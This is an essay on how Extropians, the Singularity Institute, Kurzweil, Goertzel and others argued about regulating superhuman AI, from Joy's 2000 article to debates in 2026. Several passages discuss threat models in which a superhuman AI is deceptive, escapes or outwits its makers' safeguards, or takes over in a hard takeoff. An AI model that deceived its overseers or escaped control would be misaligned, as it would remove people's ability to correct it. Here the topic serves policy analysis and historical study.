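# Transhumanist and Singularitarian views on AI regulation, from the Extropians to effective accelerationism

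## The groups and the two questions that divided them

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome human biological limits such as ageing and fixed intelligence. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957, and the organised movement took shape in California in the late 1980s. Around 2000 it consisted of a few small organisations, an occasional conference and a great deal of email. Many of the people in it expected machines more intelligent than any human, possibly within their own lifetimes, and generally looked forward to them. They disagreed about whether governments should have any say in the matter, and some of the same people still disagree about it today, with a much larger audience.

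In 1993, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the movement its central idea, the Singularity. This is the expected point at which smarter-than-human intelligence makes change too fast or too strange to foresee. The statistician I. J. Good had described the mechanism in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that beats people at every intellectual task can design a better machine than people can, and the better machine can do the same again. Nobody knew how fast this process would go. In a soft takeoff, AI would improve gradually, and a legislature could follow it and correct its statutes along the way. In a hard takeoff, AI would go from roughly human to far superhuman too fast for society to respond, so everyone would have to rely on whatever goals the builders had already given the machine.

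That possibility accounts for two more terms. Friendly AI is the Singularity Institute's name for a superhuman AI whose own goals are benevolent and stay so as it rewrites itself. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as a risk of wiping out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically limiting its potential. An Extropian named Mark Plus coined "Singularitarian" in 1991 for anyone who believed in the Singularity, and the word later narrowed to mean someone who works to bring about a good one.

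### Four organisations

The Extropy Institute came first. Max More, a doctoral student in philosophy at the University of Southern California, and his fellow student T. O. Morrow launched the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 (they meant the word as the opposite of entropy). An email list followed in 1991 and the institute in 1992. The institute held five conferences between 1994 and 2001. In *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, the sociologist Hughes (2002) writes that the list and its offshoots had thousands of subscribers, but that most Extropians had never met another one.

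The magazine covered libertarian politics from its first issue. In 1991 it published Morrow's "Privately Produced Law" and More's "Order Without Orderers". One of More's five Extropian principles was "spontaneous order", the idea that markets generate order and states stifle it, which Hughes traces to Friedrich Hayek and Ayn Rand. In 2000 More replaced that principle with two milder ones, "open society" and "self-direction", and wrote that Extropian thought was not as such libertarian. Most people on the list remained libertarian. In a poll of participants in February and March 2002, 56% called themselves libertarian or "anarchist/self-governance", and another 15% chose alternatives that mostly amounted to a minimal state. More than 80% were men and more than half were under 30.

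Bostrom and the British utilitarian David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association (WTA) in early 1998, though Hughes (2009), in *Transhumanist politics, 1700 to the near future*, gives 1997. They wanted an organization that was more academic than the Extropy Institute and open to the whole political spectrum. Its founding Declaration held that being open to new technology works better than trying to ban it. It also acknowledged that intelligent life might go extinct through "some disaster or war involving advanced technologies", and called for a social order able to carry out responsible decisions. An Extropian could readily accept the first point, but the second and third give government a role. The WTA had about 1,500 basic members in 2002 and roughly 3,000 in 2005. Hughes reports that by April 2009 it had more than 5,000 in over 100 countries and had renamed itself Humanity+.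 He also reports that 40 to 50% of transhumanists polled were on the left and only about a quarter were on the economic right.

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) was a small research charity built around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI who founded it in 2000 with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. His first aim was to speed up the development of superhuman AI. Within about eight months he had begun to doubt that high intelligence leads to benevolence, and he turned from the problem of building a powerful AI to that of building a Friendly one. From 2006 the institute ran a yearly Singularity Summit, at first with Stanford University and with funding from the investor Peter Thiel. It was still small in 2011, when its offices were four apartments in Berkeley. In January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its politics are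 harder to label than those of the other three groups because it focused much more on AI design than on the size of government.

Bostrom and Hughes founded the last of these groups, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), in 2004. The think tank has a few dozen fellows and affiliated scholars, some of whom decline to call themselves transhumanists. Its position is technoprogressive, meaning that it wants democratic government to regulate new technologies for safety and share out their benefits.

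These groups' memberships overlapped a good deal. Bostrom co-founded two of them. He and Yudkowsky both wrote on the Extropian list, More contributed to the WTA's founding documents, and the Extropy Institute formally affiliated with the WTA after what Hughes remembers as a tense start. The polls of "Extropians" and of "transhumanists" may well have included some of the same people, so the gap between 56% libertarian in one and a quarter on the economic right in the other is at best a rough guide to how the groups' politics differed.

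### Hughes's account of the left and the libertarians

Much of the written history of these factions comes from Hughes, who was a party to the dispute. He became secretary of the WTA in 2001 and later its executive director. His 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg* argued for a social-democratic transhumanism. In 2000 he exposed a neo-Nazi website that called itself transhumanist, and the WTA formally disowned that fringe in February 2002.

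According to Hughes, the Enlightenment left two political legacies, an egalitarian one that relied on a strong democratic state and a more Anglo-American one that relied on markets, and transhumanists are still arguing over them. Before the Second World War, the left had the stronger claim to futurism. It lost its enthusiasm for grand technology after Nazi eugenics and the atomic bomb, and under the influence of environmentalism, and the libertarians of the 1970s and 1980s took its place. This produced the Extropians, and the WTA was partly a European reaction to them. In April 2009, Hughes thought the movement was shifting toward his view, because transhumanists had started to engage with regulation and security policy, which had weakened "the anti-statist right".

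A few years later he gave a different account, dating a turn towards libertarian and anarcho-capitalist transhumanism to about 2009, the year of his optimistic survey. He claimed that the left had lost its place on the WTA's board while libertarians and Singularitarians came to dominate the movement with Thiel's help. He had seen the events at close range, but from the losing side. Board seats and a rich backer are evidence of who ran the organisations, but not of whether the members had changed their minds.

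In *Cosmos-Politanism* (2024), Bell and Taillandier, outside historians of political thought, also find this basic division in the dominant liberal forms of transhumanism since the Cold War. They contrast the Extropian rejection of state sovereignty, represented by More, with a programme of global technology governance that mixes state and market regulation, represented by Bostrom.

### Bill Joy's article

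In April 2000 the technology magazine *Wired* published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Joy warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) could make humans an endangered species. He took the history of the atomic scientists as proof that a technology can acquire a momentum of its own and that its builders must take personal responsibility early. He proposed relinquishment, which meant that humanity should give up developing the most dangerous of these technologies, including intelligent machines. Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, a newspaper account from that October, describes the piece as a challenge to technologists to consider the moral side of their work.

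The Extropians had heard calls for restraint before, usually from people they could dismiss as ignorant of technology, but Joy was harder to dismiss. The subscriber who brought his article to the list in March thought it "pretty standard Luddite stuff", bizarre only because Joy had written it. More (2000), in *Re: Luddites are everywhere!*, answered before reading the article and mentioned that an argument had already begun on a private *Wired* mailing list that included Joy. Clements (2000), replying under the same heading, had read it and expected "a watershed event".

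Within two months, More published a full reply, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), in which he accuses Joy of ignoring earlier thinking about future technologies and of being unrealistic about relinquishment. The press release, which More also posted to the list as *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy* (2000), reduces the case to two claims, that giving up these technologies "will not promote our survival and is unethical". These claims need separate support. The first is a prediction, which other critics of Joy supported by arguing that a ban would drive the work underground or into less hesitant countries and so leave everyone in more danger. The second would hold even if a ban worked perfectly, because it concerns the people who would go without the cures and longer lives that the technology might bring. More later generalized this kind of reasoning into the proactionary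 principle, which makes freedom to innovate the default.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil took a middle course. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) held that the developments Joy feared were inevitable, and recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. So by the end of 2000 the three options were to prohibit superhuman AI, leave it free, or regulate it. Kurzweil fits the third only loosely, since a profession can write guidelines and oversee its own members without a statute. The people who wanted an elected government to regulate AI were mostly on the WTA's left.

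Joy's article also pushed the Extropians towards ordinary politics. In 2001 the artist Natasha Vita-More, who was married to More, announced a Progress Action Coalition to defend genetic engineering, nanotechnology and AI against opponents "ranging from Bill Joy to Greenpeace". Hughes predicted that a lobby for science would sooner or later have to deal with the awkward fact that the state pays for a lot of it.

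### Faster or slower, and under whose control

Whether AI should come faster or slower is a separate question from whether the state should control it, and early transhumanists answered the two in several combinations. Hughes's remark points to a lasting tendency to treat them as one question, as if governments could only slow AI down.

| Position | When should superhuman AI come? | Should the state control it? |
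|---|---|---|
| Joy, 2000 | Never, if people can agree to give it up | Probably, if everyone is to comply |
| Extropians | As soon as free inventors can build it | No |
| SIAI, 2001 | Soon, provided the first one is Friendly | No |
| Kurzweil, 2000 | It is coming in any case | Oversight of some kind |
| Technoprogressives | When it is safe and its benefits are shared | Yes, democratically |

The combinations that sound odd today have older examples. The British scientist J. D. Bernal, one of the interwar socialists with whom Bell and Taillandier begin their history, wanted science to remake humanity quickly and thought Soviet central planning was the best way to organise the work. The opposite combination is also possible. A scientist who follows Joy's appeal to conscience and drops a line of research slows technological development without state involvement.

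The left and libertarian wings in Hughes's history differ mainly over the second question. Technoprogressives and Extropians both welcomed advanced technology, and a technoprogressive who wanted safety rules did not necessarily want a later Singularity. For the same reason, the Singularitarians do not fit neatly into his scheme. Hughes said the Singularity appealed to libertarians because it arrives by itself and so demands no collective action. That may be fair to the Extropians he was describing, but Yudkowsky's institute believed that a good outcome required deliberate work before the event. It expected a small group of programmers to do that work, with no role for a parliament.

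The term "accelerationist" belongs to a later period. In today's AI debate it means someone who wants AI as fast as possible and opposes most legal limits on it, so it implies a particular answer to each of the two questions. A present-day reader would have trouble classifying SIAI using only that term and its opposite. In 2001 the institute wanted superhuman AI soon and wanted no regulation, the same answers the Extropians gave. But it also took seriously the chance that such a machine would kill everyone, and that fear was a large part of its reason for hurrying. It favoured selective support, which means speeding up the technology you want to arrive first. Its successor, MIRI, still has that fear but has changed both answers, and now asks for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

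## The Extropian case for developing AI without state control

According to More, there was practically no chance that the whole world would give up genetic engineering, nanotechnology and AI. Six billion people would have to agree, and many of them badly needed the medicines and goods that these technologies might bring. Their governments would want the weapons that the technologies made possible. Nuclear weapons had spread despite being terrifying and fairly easy to detect, so More saw no way to keep every company and hidden group from working on the new technologies. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* he also argued that a partial ban would be worse than none, because only careful people would obey it. He called this unilateral disarmament. He thought open societies should instead develop the technologies faster and work on defences as they went.

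He granted that runaway AI was a danger, and wanted "preventative measures against rogue AIs", though he didn't say what they would be. His main answer was that people should keep connecting computers to their bodies and organisations as the machines improved, so that there would never be a separate race of machines to confront.

The disarmament analogy works better for engineered germs than for AI. A laboratory that understands a germ can make a vaccine against it. If the danger is that a superhuman AI escapes its makers' control, careful developers gain nothing by building it first unless they know how to control it. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, was sceptical of the plan to merge with the machines. He hoped that amplifying human intelligence would prove safer than building AI, but couldn't convince himself. He worried that amplified individuals would form "a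 rather sinister elite", since humans evolved to treat competition as deadly, and thought a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder.

More began his ethical objection by reading Joy's argument as a form of Pascal's wager, in which giving up a few technologies sacrifices little and might prevent extinction, so it is the obvious bet. More denied that the sacrifice would be small, because ageing and disease already kill everyone, one at a time, which he called the "serial extinction of humanity". He also wrote that relinquishment would not necessarily be the most ethical choice even if it did improve the odds of survival, because he found mere survival inadequate without the search for knowledge and progress. Someone who cares more about survival than More did could accept all of his facts except his estimate of the odds and still want limits on AI.

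### The proactionary principle

More's general rule came out of the Vital Progress Summit, a 2004 Extropy Institute meeting that criticised the precautionary principle then appearing in environmental treaties. The July 2005 version, *The Proactionary Principle*, refers to nine components but lists ten.

| Component | What it requires of decision makers |
|---|---|
| Freedom to innovate | Whoever proposes a restriction bears the burden of proof |
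| Objectivity | Use structured forecasts and available science, with checks against bias |
| Comprehensiveness | Consider every reasonable alternative, including no action, and count lost opportunities |
| Openness | Take account of everyone affected and let them contribute |
| Simplicity | Use methods no more complex than necessary |
| Triage | Deal with known threats before hypothetical ones |
| Symmetrical treatment | Judge technological and natural risks by the same standard |
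| Proportionality | Restrict only where harm is both probable and severe enough, and no more than it warrants |
| Prioritisation | Put people before other species, immediate threats before distant ones, and irreversible effects before passing ones |
| Renew and refresh | Fix a later point at which to reconsider the decision |

In *The Proactionary Principle*, a chapter in an anthology he co-edited, More (2013) reduced the ten to five "Pro-Actions": be objective and comprehensive, prioritise natural and human risks, embrace diverse input, make response and restitution proportionate, and revisit and revise. He moved the point about the burden of proof to the preamble and gave more prominence to restitution, arguing that a producer whose technology does harm, or a user responsible for the harm, should pay for it quickly.

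Most of this is ordinary good practice that many regulators would accept, but the burden of proof is contentious. Under the Wingspread statement, a well-known formulation of the precautionary principle from the late 1990s, a threat of harm justifies precautions even where science has not fully established cause and effect, and the proponent of the activity must carry the burden of proof. More puts that burden on whoever wants to stop the activity. He objects that activists can otherwise block an invention just by imagining a worst case, while nobody examines the harm that blocking it would do.

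More made his task easier by arguing against a strict version of the precautionary principle. The 2005 text also gives an unattributed "alternative formulation" under which society should permit no new technology until science proves it harmless. The Rio Declaration of 1992, which the same text quotes, is much milder. It covers only "serious or irreversible damage", and it rules out using uncertainty to justify postponing *cost-effective* measures. That is fairly close to More's own requirement of proportionality.

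### How the two principles treat a training licence

Suppose a government proposes requiring companies to get a licence before training an AI system above a compute threshold, a legal cutoff based on the amount or speed of computation.

Under the Wingspread wording, a critic need only raise the threat that a large system might acquire dangerous abilities or pursue unintended goals, and the company then has to show that its system will be safe. This is hard to do for a system that does not exist yet, so an agency that took the wording literally would hardly ever grant a licence. Under the less strict Rio wording, a licence that required security and testing could pass as a cost-effective measure against irreversible damage, but refusing to license anyone would need a much better justification.

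Under More's principle, the government must justify requiring a licence to train AI. It must show that the harm is both likely and severe enough to matter, and compare the licence with alternatives such as making companies pay for damage. It must also account for the discoveries the licence would delay and the chance that training would move abroad. If it still wants a licence, it must keep the licence narrow and set a date to review it. A light licence for a few of the largest training runs might meet these requirements, but a general one probably wouldn't.

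The arithmetic is the same in both cases. Let *p* be the probability that unlicensed training causes a catastrophe, *L* the size of the loss, *r* the fraction of the risk that a licence removes, and *C* the full cost of the licence, including lost benefits. The licence is worth having if

*r* × *p* × *L* > *C*.

Nobody knows how likely superhuman AI is to cause serious harm, so the decision to restrict it depends on who bears the burden of proof. The Wingspread Statement in effect treats the risk as large enough to justify restrictions until the company shows otherwise, while Max More in effect treats it as too small until the government shows otherwise.

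More's rule also departs from this arithmetic because he would consider a restriction only when the harm is severe and has a significant probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of eight million lives, but it could still fail his probability test. His priorities also conflict in the case of extinction through AI, which is both hypothetical and irreversible. He puts known threats before hypothetical ones and irreversible effects before temporary ones, but he doesn't say which priority comes first.

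A default in favour of innovation makes most sense where people can learn from mistakes. More's argument for learning by acting is a good one for most inventions, since a faulty product injures some people and its makers then improve it, but it fails if the first serious error leaves nobody to correct it. David Wood, a British futurist who shares More's hopes for superintelligence, distinguishes "harm" from "ruin". In *The rise of AI*, Wood (2023) would let local failures happen so that people could learn from them, but would apply a different standard to global ones. More (2013) discusses extinction and recommends thinking about such risks without obsessing over them, because stopping progress is itself risky. His example is developing faster defences against engineered germs, which is again a case where the defence is separate from the weapon.

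The choice of default also affects who benefits and who bears the risks. Holbrook and Briggle (2013), in *Knowing and acting*, compare the two principles using fossil fuels, and point out that how much knowledge people demand before acting tends to depend on their position. Fossil fuel companies profit from going ahead but don't bear the full burden of the pollution. Similarly, an AI company could take the profits from a risky system while everyone else shares the danger.

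### Knowledge, displacement, lost benefits and competition

More's default draws support from several arguments that can stand or fall separately.

The argument about knowledge comes from Hayek. Facts about what works and what it costs are spread among many people, so a central office will always know less than the developers it supervises. Max More adds an argument about incentives from the economist Gordon Tullock. Even a well-informed agency can fall under the influence of the industry it regulates, or protect itself by refusing permission.

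But developers may not have the relevant knowledge either. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that its designers expected to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, and the fallout killed people and exposed more than a thousand to serious radiation. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, opens a talk on the risks of superintelligence with this case. An Extropian could fairly reply that Castle Bravo was a government project, but the experts closest to the work made the mistake, so leaving the decision to them would not have helped. Hayek's argument is also strongest where prices carry information, and the price of an AI system does not include the risk to people who never bought it.

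This is why liability law matters so much to More's position. If developers had to pay for the harm they cause, they would have a reason to use their private knowledge to prevent it. A blog post from LawAI, a legal think tank, argues that governments' limited expertise in managing AI risk is a reason to prefer liability to detailed rules. It also warns that the usual standard, reasonable care, may be inadequate for the most serious AI risks. Existing liability law, on which More relies, is limited. According to Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, AI developers are generally liable only if they neglected well-established precautions that would have prevented the harm, and few such precautions exist for a new technology. Nobody could sue after human extinction, but courts could act on near misses, such as an AI that tried to escape control and failed, if these happened first.

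More's claim that bans move work to less careful places is plausible for a ban in one country. It is much weaker against an agreement that covers every country able to do the work, so he had to insist that no such agreement was possible. His example of nuclear weapons doesn't quite prove that. Restrictions didn't stop the bomb from spreading, but they have kept most countries from getting it. Eighty years after its invention, only nine states have one, although many more could have built it. Whether AI is as easy to police as a uranium plant depends on practical questions about chips and inspections.

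The economic argument concerns forgone benefits. Econlib (2007), an economics site, identified opportunity cost as the basis of More's whole discussion, since progress prevented by a ban is as real a loss as an accident. Regulators do tend to neglect this loss, because it is easier to identify the people harmed by a bad drug than those a good one would have saved. But forgone benefits can also justify caution, since extinction would destroy all of them, while a delay would postpone most of them, though too long for people who die in the meantime. A narrow rule might also restrict only the most powerful general systems and leave medical AI alone, in which case delay would sacrifice fewer benefits than More assumes.

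Vinge argued, with some dread, that competition would keep progress towards superhuman intelligence going even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. He wrote that each advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that forbidding it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

Vinge describes a race in which each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does. This is true only if the winner gains something. If both governments believe that an uncontrolled AI would kill everyone, including its builders, then arriving first is not an advantage, and each has a reason to stop if it can check that the other has stopped too. The governments in Vinge's scenario are afraid but continue anyway, so each must either doubt the danger or distrust the others, which is possible but not inevitable.

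Vinge's view that nobody could stop the technology is also in tension with More's. More wrote in the 2013 chapter that progress is not inevitable over years and decades, and that entrenched interests have used precaution to block it. If bans never worked, he would have had little reason to campaign against them. The two views are consistent only if bans stop law-abiding people and nobody else, which is again the argument that a ban amounts to unilateral disarmament.

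### Kurzweil's exception for AI

Kurzweil agreed with More that broad relinquishment would fail and would deprive people of great benefits, but he was more comfortable with regulation. For biotechnology and nanotechnology he favoured "fine-grained relinquishment", giving up particular dangerous practices while leaving the field open. For example, he thought nobody should build machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. In October 2005 he and Joy, who had been on opposite sides of the dispute of 2000, wrote in the *New York Times* to criticise the publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome. They wanted to keep the genome out of circulation without halting research on influenza.

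Max More accepted voluntary restraint of this kind and gave examples. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler proposed machines that would stop working without some rare ingredient, and Ralph Merkle proposed a "broadcast architecture" to keep them under control. But More thought careless developers wouldn't bother with such safeguards.

These safeguards work because the designer understands the machine and the machine cannot outwit the designer. Kurzweil saw that these conditions do not hold for superhuman AI. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he wrote that no purely technical strategy would work against it, because a greater intelligence can get around a lesser one's measures. He relied instead on the society that produced the AI. He argued that AI would reflect human values if it developed in small steps in an open market, with customers accepting or rejecting each step, and gradually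 became part of human bodies and brains.

Oddly, Kurzweil was most willing to regulate the technologies for which he had the best technical safeguards, yet he proposed to trust the market with AI, where his safeguards were weakest. His approach depends on a soft takeoff, because customers need time to reject a bad step. Customers also judge a product by what it does for them, which may be a poor guide to how it would behave once it no longer depended on their approval.

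### Goertzel's case for open development

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had served for a time as the Singularity Institute's director of research, which made him closer to it than most of its critics. He helped to popularise the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle the full range of problems people can, and led OpenCog, an open-source project to build it. In October 2010 he published "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)". The scary idea was that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race.

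Goertzel thought this was possible but that the institute had never properly argued for it, so he reconstructed the argument himself. In his reconstruction, a mind drawn at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people. Human values are complex and fragile, so a rough copy might go badly wrong, and a hard takeoff could then put such a mind in charge before anyone corrected it. Goertzel replied that developers would build an AGI on purpose, rather than pick a mind at random, and would teach it and live with it. He also doubted that human values were so fragile that a near miss must end in disaster. He expected a period when AGIs would be roughly at human level and researchers could study them. He thought a theory of safe AGI would come out of those experiments, which a ban would prevent.

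The best objection to Goertzel's plan is that an AGI's makers may learn little from its good behavior when it is young about how it will behave once it is much more capable than they are. The plan works only if they can study the AGI for long enough and their findings still hold afterwards. But Goertzel was right that nobody can prove much about a machine's safety without some idea of how it will work.

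Ben Goertzel preferred to develop AGI in the open. In "Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness" (2012), he and Joel Pitt argued that openness lets many people find faults and makes it harder for a small group to use AGI for its own ends. But publication cannot be undone, and open code also reaches the careless builders Max More worried about. If safety takes longer to work out than capability, openness may help those builders before it helps the people looking for faults.

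Goertzel did not consistently oppose control. In another 2012 paper, he asked whether humanity should build an "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman system with worldwide surveillance powers, to delay the Singularity until people understood it better. He treated this as a serious option but did not firmly endorse it.

### Their positions since 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Kurzweil did not sign it. He said that spring that the criterion was too vague and that those who paused might fall far behind those who refused. He also cited AI's benefits for medicine, education and energy, and thought more tailored measures could address the safety concerns. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) he discussed technical research on keeping AI in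 line with human intentions and was cautiously hopeful about it, a softer position than his 2005 claim.

Goertzel also opposed the pause. He told the news agency AFP in May 2023 that systems like ChatGPT could not become human-level general intelligences, and that a free society should not ban them, just as it should not ban the internet. In October 2025 he responded to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with the essay "Why 'Everyone Dies' Gets AGI All Wrong". The essay repeats much of his 2010 argument that an AGI's values will depend on how people build and raise it, and adds that decentralised development is safer.

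More's 2023 essay *Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity* drew on a list of eight conditions for an AI catastrophe, including that the AI is agentic, uncontrollable, deceptive and able to improve itself. Multiplying their probabilities gives a small number, about 0.4% if each is 50%. Wood objected in June 2023 that there are many separate routes to disaster, so the probabilities should be added. Five independent routes at 2% each give a total risk of nearly 10%. The result of the multiplication also depends heavily on how correlated the conditions are. If each has a 90% chance once the earlier ones hold, the product is 43%.

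More replied on 26 June 2023 in a comment under Wood's post. He admitted that the multiplication had made him uneasy and that adding made sense for the full range of AI risks, but he still thought his approach mostly appropriate for the scenario of AI doom. He denied wanting AI as fast as possible with no safety measures. He wanted to hold creators and users accountable through existing liability law, including product recall, as well as contract law and insurance, and noted that these measures would slow AI down compared with doing nothing. He opposed a central Department of AI, citing American nuclear regulation as a warning. His position differs considerably from that of the effective accelerationists, who appeared in 2022.

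On 9 January 2026 More debated Yudkowsky, Vita-More and the Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), whose author calls himself firmly pro-AI, reports that More stressed the risk of *not* using AGI, since everyone alive is dying of ageing and AGI could help. An unsigned summary, Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), says he also argued that only a global authoritarian regime could prevent AI development. If the summary is accurate, that argument is the objection to Joy that he had left for another essay in 2000.

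Max More has meanwhile become less confident about the technology. In *A conversation with Max More*, an undated podcast, Prisco reports that his old friend from the Extropian list doubts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence or solve ageing in the near future, and expects adoption to be slow. If he is right, an imminent catastrophe is less likely, but a pause on those models would also do less harm, because they are not about to deliver a cure for ageing.

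## The Singularity Institute's case for building safe AI first

In 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, like the Extropians, opposed regulating AI, but mainly because he thought laws would make a deadly design more likely. He made this case in *Creating Friendly AI*, a design document of more than 200 pages that the Singularity Institute published that year. Its sixth chapter, on policy, rejects both regulation and Joy's call for relinquishment, largely because of how Yudkowsky expected computer hardware to develop.

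### Skill and computing power

Yudkowsky pictured the intelligence needed to build an AI as a slowly falling line. The line was far above any human in 2001, but it was falling because more computing power makes up for less insight. Below it stood a row of peaks representing the best AI projects of the day, and AI would arrive when the line touched the tallest peak. People usually pictured a rising line of computing power that would one day cross the fixed level of a human brain.

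Let *A*(*c*) be the skill it takes to build an AI with computing power *c*, and *F* the skill it takes to make that AI Friendly. *A*(*c*) falls as *c* grows. *F* stays where it is, because Friendliness depends on design and understanding, and a faster chip supplies neither. So a project with skill *s* can build an AI that it doesn't know how to make safe whenever

*A*(*c*) < *s* < *F*.

While computers are barely fast enough for AI, *A*(*c*) is higher than *F*, so anyone clever enough to build an AI is clever enough to make it Friendly. Yudkowsky thought this was true of the computers of 2001 and hoped it would still be true when AI first became possible. Later *A*(*c*) drops below *F*, and the gap widens with every generation of chips. He put the speed of a single chip at about a billion operations per second, doubling every couple of years, so ten years of delay would mean chips about 32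 times as fast. Eventually any good hacker could build an AI, and with a machine a thousand times as powerful as a brain, somebody might do it by accident.

He therefore thought it dangerous to slow AI research while hardware kept improving. Delay would leave *F* unchanged and lower *A*(*c*), so the AI that eventually arrived could come from a less able team. It would also have more hardware to expand into, which would make a hard takeoff faster. He concluded that Friendly AI should come as soon as possible after AI becomes feasible.

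The full version divides *F* into the skills needed to invent a theory of Friendliness, to apply one, and to accept that one is necessary. Applying a published theory is presumably easier than inventing it, so good safety research could narrow the gap even as hardware improves. This weakens his conclusion, because he showed only that delaying work on Friendliness would not make it easier. People could instead delay the rest of AI and spend the extra years on Friendliness. That delay would do harm only if better hardware lowered the first curve faster than research lowered the second.

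Yudkowsky answered that a slowdown would hinder Friendly AI work along with other AI research. He argued that public hostility to AI would extend to Friendly AI, and that a ban would end open academic discussion of it. These effects seem likely enough in a panic, but less likely under a rule that exempted or funded safety research.

His model also gives a reason to slow the development of chips, since *A*(*c*) stops falling if *c* stops growing. Yudkowsky didn't believe anyone could do this. He also wanted AI to arrive before nanotechnology, because a Friendly AI would help people handle nanotechnology, while safe nanotechnology would do less to make AI safe.

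### Four objections to regulation

Yudkowsky expected legislators to choose whichever design for a safe AI sounded most plausible to them, which he thought would be one with built-in restraints, like the laws against harming people in Isaac Asimov's robot stories. Most of the proposals he had heard were of this kind, with some feature that was supposed to be "unbreakable" or "nonremovable". He called the thinking behind them the adversarial attitude, which assumes that an AI naturally wants to dominate and that its makers must hold it back. In his view an AI wants only what its design leads it to want, and "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost."

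Legislators who thought this way would see the best parts of his design as loopholes. For example, he wanted the AI to be able to rewrite itself, and to treat its programmers' statements about right and wrong as evidence that might be mistaken. This is a good objection to a law that prescribes how an AI's goals must work, but it has little bearing on a law about who pays for damage, or one that makes a company report what it is building.

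He also disliked the proposal for a review board of eminent scientists. He conceded that such a board could do some good even if it understood Friendliness no better than the average researcher, as long as it was more competent than the worst of the leading projects. But it would impose its ideas on the other projects too, and he doubted that the benefit to one project would outweigh the chaos in the rest. He preferred to trust the process by which the smartest researchers get ahead.

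His own beliefs support the case for the board more than he acknowledged. If one unfriendly AI can kill everyone, stopping the worst project is worth a lot of disruption to the others, unless the board also ruins the design of a project that would have come first and been safe. He also compared the board with the projects only on competence. A team can understand the danger and still neglect safety because a rival is close behind, a pressure that a board outside the race doesn't face.

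He also worried that politics would stop the theory from developing. He expected to improve on *Creating Friendly AI*, and thought that once any theory had legal force, lobbying would replace the free exchange of ideas. The theory did need more work. Nine years later, his institute was still listing basic research on stable goals that it hoped others would take up.

The last objection was about enforcement. Yudkowsky did not believe anyone could write a law that a court could objectively verify and that would also guarantee a Friendly AI. The Foresight Guidelines on nanotechnology recommended that a self-copying machine encrypt its blueprint, so that any copying error would scramble it. An inspector can check for that fairly easily, but it is much harder to check whether an AI's programmers have avoided rationalisation in what they tell it about morality. Yudkowsky compared a Friendliness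 statute to a law requiring modular code, meaning programs in neatly separated parts. A programmer who doesn't understand modularity will write code that only looks modular.

Few safety laws meet that standard. A driving test doesn't guarantee that the driver will never hit anyone, and a rule about AI can be worthwhile even if it removes only part of the risk. Yudkowsky's objection shows that a statute could not solve the problem by itself. He preferred informal pressure from people who were free to judge each project as a whole and had lists of design features and test problems to help them. He also had an objection of principle, which More would have recognised, that the argument "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others" stops working as soon as a second person makes it.

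### Why he thought relinquishment would fail

Joy had written that "we" must give up these technologies. Yudkowsky replied that humanity is not united enough to act as a "we", and that a united humanity could end world hunger much more easily than it could give up AI. As a test case, he wanted to see the whole planet give up nuclear weapons, which have few civilian uses.

So far this is close to More's argument. Yudkowsky added a distinction between technologies that matter when they become common and "catalytic" ones that matter as soon as anybody has them. Human cloning is the first kind, so a ban that confines it to a few secretive and expensive clinics has largely succeeded. A ban on AI, which is catalytic, has failed if even one group gets around it.

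He also thought a ban would become less effective over time. Even if the United States and most other countries outlawed AI research, chips would keep improving, and the ability to build AI would spread from countries that ignored the ban to smaller factions and then to a lone hacker. A ban would therefore delay AI by a few years but leave its development to people who were less likely to care about Friendliness.

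Yudkowsky attributed the appeal of relinquishment to people's urge to run from danger, even when a small change of course would be safer. In his example, one plan has a supposed 5% chance of avoiding existential risk entirely and a 95% chance of leading to a 90% risk. Another plan is certain to carry a 20% risk. Someone who finds all such risks equally intolerable may choose the first plan, although its total risk is 85.5%.

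The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on the figures, which Yudkowsky did not offer as estimates for AI. If trying to build Friendly AI carries a 60% risk, and a ban has an even chance of holding but leads to a 90% risk if it fails, then the ban is the better choice, with a total risk of 45%. To rule out a ban, he needed to show that it had almost no chance of working and that his own plan was fairly safe. He argued for the first point at length and for the second much less.

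### Selective support

He proposed selectively supporting Friendly AI instead. The institute ran its own project, tried to persuade other projects to take Friendliness seriously, and circulated its theory as widely as it could.

Yudkowsky's approach appealed to a tiny charity because it didn't require a minimum amount of political power. A campaign for a law may spend years gathering support and change no laws until it has a majority, whereas a researcher who joins a Friendly AI project can be useful on the first day. Others who agree with the choice of technology can add their efforts, but researchers don't have to wait for them.

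However, building the first AI has its own threshold, which is finishing first. If the first superhuman AI determines the future, a Friendly project that finishes second achieves very little, no matter how much support it had. The institute's theory and persuasion were less exposed to this problem because they could help whichever project came first. It is also hard to help only Friendly projects, because an insight into how to build a Friendly AI may be just as useful to someone who wants to build an AI and doesn't care whether it is Friendly.

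### Would the leading researchers be careful?
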